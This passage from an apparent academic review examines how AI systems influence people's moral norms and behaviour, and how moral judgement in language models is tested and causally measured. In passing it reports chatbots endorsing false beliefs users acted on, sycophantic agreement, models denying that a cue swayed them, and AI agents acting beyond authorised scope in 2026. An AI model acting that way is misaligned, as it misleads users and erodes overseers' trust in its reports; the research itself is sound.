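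For the final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. People talked by text to a canvasser, to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, to a chatbot about something non-political. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

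This experiment is unusually strong evidence of behaviour modulation. Unlike Kim and colleagues' experiment with Pepper, it had a control group that received no appeal, so it shows that the AI increased donations. But the stakes were low, and people may give away a bonus they have just received more easily than money they already had. The canvassers also had to work by text, and they may do much better in conversation on a doorstep.

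It is much harder to say whether the AI influenced people through norms. Its instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Somebody who already believes in helping children when it costs little might learn that a pound does more than she thought, and conclude that she ought to give. That would be normative influence by way of a fact, as when Marta learnt that her father's medicine caused drowsiness. Someone else might give because the conversation was pleasant. People rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques they were asked about, including ones the AI had no instructions to use. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings may only reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

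Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. About four and a half months after the conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, so there is no sign that the AI had left people with a lasting sense that they should support the charity. Among those who gave their policy opinions again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Lyu's and Teng's teams stopped after two weeks, so their results provide little evidence of how long a moral view lasts after people stop talking to the chatbot.

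### Conversations that nobody staged

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the topics. AI companies hold records of millions of conversations that users started for their own reasons, on subjects such as a divorce or a dying parent. These records show real use, which experiments can only imitate, but they have no control group.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, catalogues values found in real conversations with a language model and arranges them in a hierarchy. The catalogue helps show what a chatbot tells people in practice, which may differ from what its makers intended, but it does not show whether the chatbot influences them. If a chatbot stresses honesty while helping someone with a letter of resignation, the user may become more honest, ignore the advice, or have been honest already. When a chatbot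 and a user express the same value, the user may even have influenced the chatbot, since it may just be repeating what the user said, which sycophancy makes more likely.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to a record of influence. It examines real conversations for signs of "disempowerment", and separates distortions of users' beliefs about reality, their value judgements and their actions. The last two correspond roughly to normative influence and behaviour modulation. The study also distinguishes conversations that only carry a risk from cases of "actualized" disempowerment, with signs that the harm occurred.

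It found such cases for both beliefs and actions. Some users accepted false ideas about reality that the AI had endorsed and acted on them by filing documents, ending relationships, moving house or confronting supposed conspirators. Most still believed the ideas. Others sent people close to them messages that the AI had drafted, and then regretted it. One wrote, "it wasn't me", and another, "I should have listened to my own intuition."

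These regrets illustrate that behaviour modulation need not involve a change in moral outlook. The users seem to have kept their own idea of how to treat a partner or a friend, since otherwise they would have had nothing to regret. They sent messages that didn't fit that idea, perhaps because the draft was already there and sounded better than anything they could have written themselves.

For value judgements, *Who's in Charge?* found no actualized cases, but warns that this doesn't show there are none. Its method detects such harm only if users recognise it and say so, and people whose values have shifted may not notice for years, if ever. An outsider can check a false belief about a conspiracy against the facts, but someone who has gradually come to think that she owes her family nothing will probably say she has finally seen the truth, and she might be right. The better a chatbot is at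 changing people's values, the less likely they are to complain. The study may therefore have found regretted messages but no value changes only because regret is easier to detect.

More generally, it is hard to tell from conversation records whether a chatbot caused a user's action. Suppose a researcher read in Marta's conversations that the chatbot advised her to report her father if he kept driving, and that a week later she wrote, "I've done it." The chatbot might not have caused the report. She might already have made up her mind and wanted support, or her brother might have persuaded her by phone that morning. The researcher also has only her word that she sent the report, and can't identify users who followed similar advice but didn't mention it.

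Comparing many users doesn't solve this. If people who discuss their marriages with a chatbot divorce more often than others, this may be because people with unhappy marriages have more to discuss. Companies could get better evidence by comparing conversations before and after they change a model, since users don't choose the date of the change. But other things might change at the same time, including who uses the chatbot.

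The most convincing method would be to combine the records with an experiment. A company could randomly assign users who agreed to take part to one of two versions of a chatbot, one more likely to agree with them than the other. Some weeks later, it could ask both groups what they had done about their quarrels, what they thought they owed the other person, and what they thought other people would expect of them. It could also interview the people they had quarrelled with.

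## Tests of the systems' own moral judgement

The experiments with chatbots measured effects on people, so their results would have been the same whether the chatbots had followed moral reasons or only produced persuasive sentences. Marta's chatbot told her that her father could kill someone, and she acted on it. To find out whether that fact affected the chatbot's answer, researchers would have to repeat the question with the fact changed, and then with only the wording changed.

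### Why a correct verdict proves little

A chatbot can give moral advice that every ethicist agrees with and still not have judged the case well. Suppose it tells Marta to report her father as an unsafe driver. It might have reproduced the usual reply from thousands of advice columns in its training data. It might have picked up a cue in her message, such as "I'm worried sick", and given her the answer she seemed to want. Or it might have followed a bad rule, such as that old people shouldn't drive, in which case it would also tell her to report a healthy man of 80.

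Researchers distinguish moral performance, which means producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes as the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. Haas and colleagues drew this distinction in a 2026 paper that proposes better tests. They call one obstacle the *facsimile problem*, meaning that it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data (*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, 2026). The difference matters most in cases that no test has covered. UAB, a co-author's university, gives the example of relying on a model to allocate organ transplants.

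A model's explanation of its moral verdict is limited evidence of how it reached that verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 language models overwhelmingly used the language of the two highest stages in a theory of human moral development, regardless of their size or the prompt. Some models gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose. Current methods for tracing a model's internal workings also cannot confirm that a verdict rests on the morally relevant considerations, according to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026).

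Many tests also point out the morally relevant features for the model. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises these ready-made scenarios, which are like a version of Marta's message with "dementia" underlined. It proposes scoring five abilities instead: identifying the relevant features, weighing them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when information is missing. A chatbot that can notice missing information might ask Marta what the doctor said before recommending anything.

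### The Moral Turing Test

In 2000, Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's moral discourse from a person's. They realised that a machine might fail by sounding better than a person, so they also suggested a comparative version, in which the judge decides whose answers are more moral. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran modified versions of both tests in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), using GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's most advanced language model.

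Researchers analysed the answers of 286 American adults who read ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts included robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, one passage came from an undergraduate and the other from GPT-4. The researchers chose the best student passages from a class of 68, but used the first passage GPT-4 gave for each question.

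Participants first compared the passages without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They agreed more with GPT-4's passages and rated their author as more virtuous, intelligent, fair, trustworthy and rational, and as a better person. Ratings of compassion, emotionality and bias did not differ significantly. Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect (*r* = 0.64), but this statistic mainly reflects how consistently people favoured GPT-4. Their preference was modest, with a median overall score of 1.4 on a scale from −10 (preferring the student in every pair) to 10 (preferring GPT-4 in every pair).

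Only seven participants guessed, without a hint, that an AI might have written some of the passages. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. 80% of participants were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test with the same ten answers that had passed the comparative one. Many participants mentioned word choice and length, and GPT-4's passages were longer, averaging 405 characters compared with 324.

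Both results depend heavily on who rated the answers and which human answers GPT-4's were compared with. If the researchers had used answers from professors of ethics, the same GPT-4 answers might have lost the comparison. Participants also could not ask follow-up questions, such as whether GPT-4 would have judged the robbery differently if the man had been taking back his own wallet. Their ratings are evidence of how people perceive moral writing. Aharoni and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 had moral intelligence. They point out that criminal psychopaths can also distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, as GPT-4 could.

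### Helping when it costs more

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, tested how systems act rather than what they write about morality. They give the example of a man who volunteers for a charity but goes home as soon as his date leaves, which suggests that he came to impress the date. More generally, someone who helps for a moral reason should be slower to stop when helping becomes harder than someone who helps for another reason.

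The researchers built a simulated orchard for two artificial agents, one tall and one short, which learned by trial and error to collect rewards. The tall agent could pick and eat any fruit on the trees and shrubs, but it couldn't tell red fruit from yellow. The short agent could digest only yellow fruit. It couldn't reach the trees, and its attempts to pick fruit from shrubs succeeded only 30% of the time. The researchers counted it as helping when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked it and dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

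To make helping costly, the researchers separated the red fruit from the yellow with a desert. A tall agent that crossed the desert to help lost time it could have spent eating. They also gave it a reason to care about the other's meals by changing its reward:

*r*′ = *r* − *β* × max(*T* − *S*, 0)

Here *r* is the tall agent's reward from its own fruit at that moment, and *T* and *S* are running totals of the tall and short agents' rewards, in which older rewards gradually count for less. The tall agent therefore loses reward whenever it is ahead, and *β* sets how much. If *T* is 10 and *S* is 4, an agent with *β* = 0.75 loses 4.5, and one with *β* = 0.25 loses 1.5.

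Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with *β* at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The training deserts had widths of 0 and the odd numbers from 1 to 15. The test used even widths from 0 to 20, so the agents had to adapt to new distances, including some greater than any in training. As the desert widened, the agent with the highest *β* consistently helped more than the middle one. The agent with the lowest *β* did not help at all once helping required a sacrifice.

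The test thus detected a difference that the researchers had built in, which is a point in its favour. But an agent might keep crossing the desert because it was bad at changing its habits. Mao and colleagues therefore also require that the agent respond to rising costs when the activity has no moral importance. They did not run that comparison, and they draw no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition. They think the tall agents would probably behave the same if the short one were gone.

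The motive would be debatable even if an agent met both requirements. The tall agent loses reward by being ahead, and helping reduces that loss. The agent resembles a man who gives to a beggar to relieve his own discomfort, and philosophers have long argued about whether such a man gives for the right reason.

### An example of reasons-responsiveness

Language models mostly give verdicts, so researchers can test them more directly. Suppose researchers write 100 pairs of moral problems, with the two versions in each pair differing in one relevant fact. In one version of Marta's problem, a doctor has told her father to stop driving, while in the other, the doctor has just tested him and found him safe. They also write 100 pairs in which only the wording differs, so that "my father" becomes "Dad" and the sentences are reordered.

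| What differs within the pair | Pairs in which the model's verdict changes |
|---|---|
| A relevant fact | 90% |
| Only the wording | 40% |

This invented model changes its verdict in 90% of pairs that differ in an important fact, but also in 40% of pairs where nothing important has changed. Any pair that differs in a fact also differs in wording, so some of the changes in the first group may be responses to wording alone. The gap of 50 percentage points is therefore a better guide than the 90% to how far the model responds to the facts. A model that decided each verdict by coin toss would change it in about half of the pairs of both kinds, so its gap would be about zero.

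Researchers should still report both figures. A model that scored 55% and 5% would have the same gap, but it would be much steadier and would miss far more of the facts that matter. Researchers must also check that the verdict changes in the right direction, since a chatbot that told Marta to report her father only after the doctor had cleared him would count as a success in the table. Somebody also has to decide which facts are relevant, which can itself be a moral question.

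### How the story and the question affect the verdict

The robustness studies of 2026 mostly test the second row of the table by changing things that should make little or no difference. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model had to decide whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or ask for more information.

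Another language model rewrote the posts. Some rewrites changed a trivial detail, such as the weather. Others told the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual phrases. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and agreed that all preserved the central conflict. The researchers also left some posts unchanged and varied how they asked the question.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
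|---|---|
| None: the same question, asked three times | 8.3% |
| Trivial edit to the story | 7.5% |
| Different point of view | 24.3% |
| Model explains before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| Story only, with no request for a verdict | 55.0% |

Trivial edits changed the verdicts no more than asking again did, but changing the narrator's point of view changed them a great deal. When a rewrite changed the verdict, it usually also changed whether the narrator was judged to be at fault.

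Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's figures don't quite establish their conclusion that how the question is asked matters more than anything else they varied. To test different ways of asking, they chose equal numbers of posts from each of the four fault verdicts assigned by GPT-4.1. In the full set, over half the verdicts blamed the other party, and these were by far the most stable. The sample therefore contained a larger share of difficult cases than the full set, which would raise the last three figures in the table.

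The 55% needs another qualification, because models that received only the story often gave sympathetic advice without a verdict, and another model had to sort their replies into categories. Two people who sorted a sample of 100 replies agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time, though they agreed 89% of the time on whether the reply blamed the narrator. The difference was still large on that simpler question, with the models putting the fault on the narrator alone in 38% of cases when asked for a verdict and in 9% when they were not. The second condition is closer to ordinary use, since most people who write to a chatbot about a quarrel don't supply a list of verdicts.

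Four models designed to reason before answering, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts across the tests. All the models in this study are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may change their verdicts less often.

### Pressure in both directions

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tests whether models yield more readily to pressure towards the right answer than towards the wrong one, since a model that never changed its answers would be stable but useless as an adviser. Nine models, from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, answered 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from ETHICS, a collection of moral problems with agreed answers. Each question had two options, and a note before it claimed, without giving a reason, that experts or a large majority favoured one of them.

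The researchers measured how often a model corrected a wrong answer under helpful pressure (the beneficial compliance rate, *BCR*) and how often it abandoned a right one under misleading pressure (the harmful compliance rate, *HCR*). Their measure of selectivity is the ratio

*A* = *BCR* / *HCR*

On factual questions, the rates under the strongest pressure were 40.2% and 31.8%, and *A* averaged 1.58 across the models. On moral questions, the rates were 36.8% and 37.1%, and *A* averaged 1.04. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models follow moral pressure almost equally often whether it points to right or wrong.

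However, before any pressure, the models chose the "right" moral answer only 50.3% of the time, which is what guessing would produce. If the right answers had been assigned at random, models would also have followed pressure towards them and away from them about equally often. The equal rates may therefore be due more to how the test labels its answers than to how the models respond to pressure.

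The published counts support this suspicion. At least seven of the nine models gave the same initial answer on about two-thirds of the moral questions, compared with about 18% if each had guessed independently. Yet on those questions, the models' answers matched the labels just 51% of the time. The models may have shared a habit, such as preferring the first option, or something may have gone wrong when the researchers turned the problems into two-option questions. Either way, the result is poor evidence that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad.

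The overall level of compliance is more informative, because it doesn't depend on the labels. An unsupported claim about what others thought reversed more than a third of the moral answers on average. The reversal rate ranged from about 10–15% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B to over 60% for GPT-4o-mini. Asking the models to reason for a sentence or two before answering raised the average to about 51%. Telling them not to conform without evidence lowered the average to about 17%, but reduced both helpful and harmful changes.

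In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) used a method that did not require right answers. They asked each question without a cue, then with a cue favouring one option, then with the same cue favouring the other. In their main task, a model had to choose which of two groups to save from death. The groups differed in size and in one characteristic, such as age, wealth or handedness. A typical cue was a sentence stating the user's preference for saving one group.

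They tested DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, with and without reasoning. They also used the existing benchmarks BBQ, which concerns social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, which concerns everyday conflicts. A cue shifted the models' choices by 15.0 percentage points on average in the rescue task, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Repeating a question without a cue shifted choices by at most 2.5 points on average.

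Reversing the cue exposed differences that a single test would miss. A model might choose rich and poor people equally often when nobody tries to influence it, yet respond much more strongly to a plea for the poor than to one for the rich. In the rescue task, 44% of the cases where a model had seemed neutral showed this kind of imbalance. Some cues pushed choices in the opposite direction, accounting for 17.7% of the statistically significant effects in the rescue task and 10.5% on BBQ, but only 0.2% on DailyDilemmas. The models' written reasoning suggests that they sometimes treated a request to favour one group as discrimination and overcorrected. That would be a response to a moral consideration, though a clumsy one, since the request doesn't change who is in danger.

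Blandfort and colleagues then asked the models whether anything had tried to influence them. In 78% of the trials they sampled from significant backfires, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. This is a reason to distrust such self-reports, but many of the denials may have been true. If a cue raises the share of choices for one group from 50% to 65%, most of those choices would have been the same without it, and nobody can tell which ones the cue changed. The researchers also caution that their audit measures choices under pressure and does not directly measure a model's values.

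### Pride, fear and a free dinner

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, come closest to testing relevant and irrelevant changes together. They used 1,008 claims from the Justice part of ETHICS, which come in groups of four that differ in small but important ways. For example, a woman may reasonably expect her boyfriend to take her out to dinner because it is their anniversary, but not because she has cheated on him. The researchers added a positive or negative emotion, such as pride or fear, to each claim without saying why the speaker felt it. Seven models rated how acceptable the claims were on a scale of 1 to 7.

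The researchers counted a reversal when the added emotion led a model to give the two unreasonable claims in a group a higher average rating than the two reasonable ones. The "up to 20%" figure comes from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which reversed 20% of groups when the emotions were negative. GPT-5.1 reversed 4% of groups with positive emotions and 3% with negative ones, and Gemini-3-Flash and the larger Qwen model did about as well.

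Emotions also shifted ratings of 4,678 everyday situations on which people's moral views differ. Positive emotions generally made models more lenient and negative ones made them stricter, by more than a point in each direction for the small Qwen-3-8B. The exception was remorse, which made models more lenient. People might reasonably think better of someone who feels remorse, even if the act was just as wrong, so remorse may be partly relevant.

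Four people who rated 100 of the situations showed no consistent pattern. Their average ratings rose slightly with both kinds of emotion, but one person became stricter with negative emotions while another became much more lenient. Saim and Jiang call the contrast with the models an alignment gap. With only four raters, it is hard to say what people in general would do.

### What a perfect score would leave open

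If a model changed its verdicts on sufficiently new and varied problems in the right direction whenever a relevant fact changed, and never when only the wording did, this would be strong evidence of reasons-responsiveness. Simple imitation would be an unlikely explanation, and Moor might well accept the model as an explicit ethical agent.

Passing a test of moral judgement would not satisfy Himma, because a system without consciousness could in principle give the same verdicts as one that felt pride and shame. It also would not settle whether the system had the beliefs and desires that Johnson requires.

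A model may also judge well but behave badly, as people do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise distinguishes moral competence from moral agency. A morally competent system that acts independently is not necessarily a moral agent. AI agents that acted outside their authorised scope in 2026 showed autonomy, but that alone did not show moral agency.

Answerability raises a different difficulty, because it depends partly on what happens after a mistake. Suppose the perfect scorer gives Marta bad advice because she left out an important fact. It might recognise the mistake as soon as she supplies the fact, and explain what it should have asked. On Fenoglio's account, it would still lack standing unless it could bear the consequences of being wrong, and no set of test questions can give it that ability.

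## How confusing the three distorts measurement

The museum could not tell from a perfect score on a moral test whether its robot raises money, or from a full donation box whether the robot understands why anyone should give. Few people would confuse such different results, but they more often mistake one claim for another that sounds like it.

### Five faulty inferences

The simplest mistake is to treat *rated agency as agency*. After seeing a picture and two sentences, participants in Ladak and colleagues' survey gave Tesla's self-driving car about the same moral agency score as a chimpanzee. That score describes the participants' impressions, and a non-working model presented the same way might have scored as high. A summary can also introduce this mistake. Jackson and Williams write that social behaviour and language lead laypeople to "naturally perceive" robots as moral agents. Shortening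 this to "robots are moral agents" turns a claim about laypeople into a claim about robots.

People also mistake changed behaviour for changed norms. In Faber and colleagues' study, students answered about 52 more questions for a short robotic table than for one 37 cm taller, and nobody would say that the difference in height had taught them a duty to help. But if the short table had also given a speech about helpfulness, many readers would have concluded from the same result that the students had learned such a duty.

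Confusing influence with agency means assuming that whatever changes people's moral views must have moral views of its own. Jackson and Williams found that people judged it more permissible to destroy a computer after a robot asked which one to destroy. But the robot asked only because its software had not yet checked whether the command was wrong, so the question is little evidence that the robot reasons well. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* warns that other parts of a robot's language software may bypass its moral checks in the same way.

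A fourth mistake is to conclude that an AI had no influence because behaviour didn't change. In Jin and colleagues' discussion groups, an AI teammate had no statistically significant effect on how often students changed their choice, yet students with a supportive AI backed up or qualified more of their claims. A researcher who counted only changed choices would have concluded that the AI made no difference.

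Finally, people mistake *lack of agency for lack of influence*. Many of the cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* were sceptical of their robot adviser's morals, but they changed their choices about as often as those with a human adviser. A museum would make this mistake if it called its talking robot "just a loudspeaker" and concluded that it couldn't affect anyone's values, because messages played over a loudspeaker can still influence people.

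The mistakes about behaviour and norms are the hardest to avoid, because a robot may well change both at once. We need some notation to see what an experiment can establish when that happens.

### Splitting the effect in two

Let *B* be the amount that a visitor gives, and let *N* be her norm belief, for instance how strongly she thinks other visitors expect a gift. Write 1 when the robot is present and 0 when it is absent. She has the belief *N*₁ if she meets the robot and *N*₀ if she doesn't. *B*(1, *N*₁) is then what she gives with the robot there and the belief it leaves her with, and *B*(0, *N*₀) is what she gives without either. Averaged over all visitors, the robot's total effect is

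*B*(1, *N*₁) − *B*(0, *N*₀) = [*B*(1, *N*₁) − *B*(1, *N*₀)] + [*B*(1, *N*₀) − *B*(0, *N*₀)]

The first bracket is the part of the robot's effect that occurs through norm belief. The robot is present in both of its terms, and only the belief changes. The second bracket is the part that occurs in other ways, since it adds the robot but holds the belief fixed. Statisticians call the belief a *mediator*, the first bracket an indirect effect and the second a direct effect.

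The equation is always true because *B*(1, *N*₀) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. But nobody can observe *B*(1, *N*₀), which is the gift of a visitor who has met the robot but still has the belief she would have had if she hadn't. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) explain in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* that this is worse than the ordinary problem of causal inference. A museum that puts the robot out on random days learns the average of *B*(1, *N*₁) from the days with the robot and the average of *B*(0, *N*₀) from the days without it. The difference between these averages is the total effect, but neither kind of day provides *B*(1, *N*₀), however many visitors come.

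Suppose visitors give £2.00 on average without the robot and £2.60 with it. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

| Average gift or effect | If little runs through norm belief | If most runs through norm belief |
|---|---|---|
| Without the robot, *B*(0, *N*₀) | £2.00 | £2.00 |
| With the robot, *B*(1, *N*₁) | £2.60 | £2.60 |
| With the robot but the old belief, *B*(1, *N*₀) | £2.50 | £2.05 |
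| Part through norm belief | £0.10 | £0.55 |
| Part by other routes | £0.50 | £0.05 |
| After the robot has left, *B*(0, *N*₁) | £2.10 | £2.55 |

The museum can't tell the two cases apart while the robot is there, but the difference matters when the rental contract comes up for renewal. If £0.55 of the increase comes through norm belief, the museum can return the robot and expect gifts of £2.55 from visitors who have already met it. If only £0.10 does, their gifts will fall to £2.10.

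The last row assumes that the new belief is worth the same amount whether or not the robot is there. Visitors might have learned from the robot that others expect a gift, yet think of it only when they see the robot again. The belief could then be worth £0.55 in the robot's presence and £0.10 in its absence, and returning visitors would give £2.10 even though most of the original effect came from the change in their beliefs. The last row also assumes that the belief lasts. If it has faded by the next visit, the museum will underestimate its earlier effect. The museum also has to follow the same people, perhaps through its membership scheme, because new visitors never acquired the belief.

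### How two effects can look like none

Now suppose the robot convinces visitors that others expect a gift, which raises the average gift by £0.40, but its odd stare makes them hurry past the box, which lowers the average by £0.40. Visitors give an average of £2.00 with or without the robot, so the museum sees no effect and sends the robot back.

In the notation above, *B*(1, *N*₀) is £1.60, so the belief part is £2.00 − £1.60 = +£0.40 and the rest is £1.60 − £2.00 = −£0.40. If the belief lasts and the two parts are additive, the people who met the robot will give £2.40 the next time they come if the robot is gone, even though it seemed to have no effect while it was there.

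Effects can also cancel out between people. Half of the visitors might give £0.40 more because they accept what the robot tells them, and the other half £0.40 less because they resent being told. The robot would have influenced everybody's giving without changing the average. To detect this, researchers need to ask people beforehand about something that predicts how they will react, such as their attitude to machines that give advice, and analyse the groups separately. An imprecise estimate is a different problem. If the estimated average effect is zero but the data are compatible with anything from −£0.50 to +£0.50, the museum cannot conclude that the robot has no average effect.

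### Finding the split

Researchers often try to find the two parts by randomising whether the robot is present, measuring people's beliefs afterwards, and calculating how much of the difference in gifts is associated with the difference in beliefs. This works only if two conditions hold, together called *sequential ignorability*. First, the robot's presence must be as good as random, which random assignment guarantees. Second, the belief must be as good as random among people in the same condition who were alike on everything measured beforehand. This kind of experiment can neither guarantee nor test the second condition.

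Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, illustrate the problem with an experiment in which Nelson, Clawson and Oxley showed 136 students a local news broadcast about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Some students saw the rally presented as a matter of free speech, and others as a threat to public order. The public order version raised the importance that students attached to public order by 0.67 points. It lowered their tolerance of the Klan by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, though that difference was not statistically significant. These results don't establish that concern for order made students less tolerant, because the researchers randomised only the broadcast. Conservative students may care more about order and also, in some cases, have more sympathy for the Klan. Politics would then affect both the mediator (concern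 for order) and the outcome (tolerance).

Museum visitors raise the same difficulty. Those who think others expect a gift may have generous friends, and may be generous themselves whatever they believe about other visitors. Measuring generosity beforehand would help with this, but not with anything the robot itself changes. Suppose the robot puts visitors in a good mood, which makes them both think better of other visitors and give more. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) cites a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that, in such a case, even data on everyone's mood would not let us separate the two parts of the robot's effect without further assumptions.

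Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto consider a mediator and an outcome that each have only two values, such as giving or not giving. Without an untestable assumption, the range of possible indirect effects then always includes zero, so the experiment cannot establish whether the indirect effect is positive or negative. Researchers who accept the assumption should at least run a *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strong a hidden factor, such as politics, would have to be to overturn their result.

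An obvious remedy is to randomise the belief as well. The museum could give some visitors a leaflet with true figures from a weekday, when few people give, and others a leaflet with true figures from a Sunday, when most do. But showing that the robot changes beliefs and that beliefs change gifts is still not enough, because different visitors may be responsible for the two results. Take two visitors and a belief scored in points:

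| | Robot's effect on belief | Effect of one point of belief on gift | Robot's effect on gift through belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor who ignores what others expect | +3 points | £0.00 | £0.00 |
| Visitor who distrusts robots | −1 point | +£0.20 | −£0.20 |
| Average | +1 point | +£0.10 | −£0.10 |

Both links are positive on average, and multiplying the averages gives +£0.10. But the true average effect through belief is −£0.10, because the only visitor who cares about other people's expectations concluded the opposite of what the robot told him. Imai and his co-authors show that this can happen whenever the links differ between people.

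They propose several better designs, each with its own assumptions. In a *parallel design*, researchers randomly divide people between two experiments. One randomises only the robot and measures the total effect, say £0.60. The other randomises both the robot and the belief, and measures how much the robot adds when the belief stays the same. If that is £0.50, the remaining £0.10 must come from the change in belief. This assumes that the leaflet affects gifts only by changing the belief, which is doubtful if it also reminds people that there is a donation box. It also assumes that the belief has the same effect on each visitor's gift with the robot as without it. *Identification of causal direct-indirect effects without untestable assumptions* (2020) avoids such assumptions by defining the direct and indirect effects differently, so that randomising both the treatment and the mediator is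 sufficient, but the effects it defines are not the two brackets in the equation above.

In a *crossover design*, the same people experience both conditions. Researchers record people's beliefs after they have either met the robot or not, then put them in the opposite condition while keeping those beliefs unchanged. The museum can do a rough version of this by removing the robot and waiting for visitors who met it to return, but it has to assume that their beliefs haven't changed in the meantime. Their donations give *B*(0, *N*₁), and subtracting the £2.00 that people give when they have never met the robot leaves the part of its effect that works through belief. Imai and his co-authors stress that nothing else may carry over from the first occasion. If a visitor who gave £3.00 last time gives the same again out of habit, the museum would mistake the effect of habit for the effect of belief.

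It is sometimes easier to hold a belief fixed than to change it. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers invented CVs that differed in whether the name sounded white or African American. The qualifications stayed the same, so a difference in the number of replies would reflect the name, not the employer's opinion of the applicant's degree. The museum could similarly put up a large sign showing the exact share of visitors who give and the share who think others should, then compare days with and without the robot. If visitors believe the sign, any effect the robot still has must come from something other than a change in those beliefs.

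None of these designs is easy to carry out with something as private as a norm belief. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) recommends experiments over purely statistical analyses of mediation, but warns psychologists that even experiments cannot overcome some of the threats to mediation analysis. In practice, a researcher can often establish that a robot changed both donations and beliefs, but can only roughly estimate how much of the change in donations came from the change in beliefs.

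### Where norm activation falls

If the robot says "please remember the box" to people who already think they should give, the reminder does not change their belief. *N*₁ equals *N*₀, so the first bracket is zero, and the second bracket contains the whole effect of the reminder, along with any giving that happened because the robot was blocking the door. The same is true of a visitor who has always known that people approve of giving but starts to care about it only when the robot looks at him. The second bracket therefore mixes normative influence with mere modulation. A researcher who found no change in norm beliefs and concluded that the robot had no normative influence would be wrong in both cases.

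One can separate norm activation by adding a third quantity, how much the norm is on a person's mind. The robot's £0.60 might then consist of £0.10 from changed beliefs, £0.35 from reminding people of beliefs they already had, and £0.15 from being in the way. Normative influence would account for £0.45, of which only £0.10 would come from norm change.

Krupka and Weber (2009), in *The focusing and informational effects of norms on pro-social behavior*, tested a similar distinction. A norm has a "focusing" influence when it affects people only because something has drawn their attention to it, and an "informational" influence when its effect grows with the number of people they see following it. They found support for both, since either thinking about what others do or observing it made people behave more generously, which means a reminder with no new information can change conduct.

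### Why agency is not in the equation

The only fact about the system that the equation includes is whether it is present. If the museum secretly replaced its robot with one that truly understands why people should give, but that says and does exactly the same things, visitors would form the same beliefs and give the same amounts. Every term in the equation would keep its value, so no data on gifts and beliefs could reveal the replacement.

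A robot that understood moral reasons might act differently. It might keep quiet when a man is counting out his bus fare, which would slightly reduce the takings from visitors. But engineers could get the same result by programming a simple robot to keep quiet whenever it sees someone counting coins. Researchers couldn't tell the two robots apart by their takings, so they would have to test them for reasons-responsiveness.

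Perceived moral agency is different because it is a state of the visitor. A visitor who thinks the robot knows right from wrong may take what it says more seriously, so a researcher could treat the visitor's score on Banks's scale as another mediator. If people gave more after reading an article about the robot's moral sense, this would show that the impression affects giving, but not that the article was true.

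### Asking people about norms

All this assumes that researchers can measure a norm belief. If they ask visitors whether it is right to give, they get personal opinions, and some visitors will try to look good. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced a method that pays people to report what others think. Participants read about a choice and rate every possible action from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn a bonus if their rating of a randomly selected action matches the most common answer in their session. A participant who sees nothing wrong with greed therefore still has a reason to rate it as inappropriate if they expect most others to do so.

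Krupka and Weber tried this with 199 people and two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version, one player starts with $10 and can give some of it away. In the "bully" version, both players start with $5, and one can give money to the other or take money from them. The possible final amounts are the same in both versions. The ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Outcome for the player who decides and the other player | Standard version | Bully version |
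|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8 and $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6 and $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
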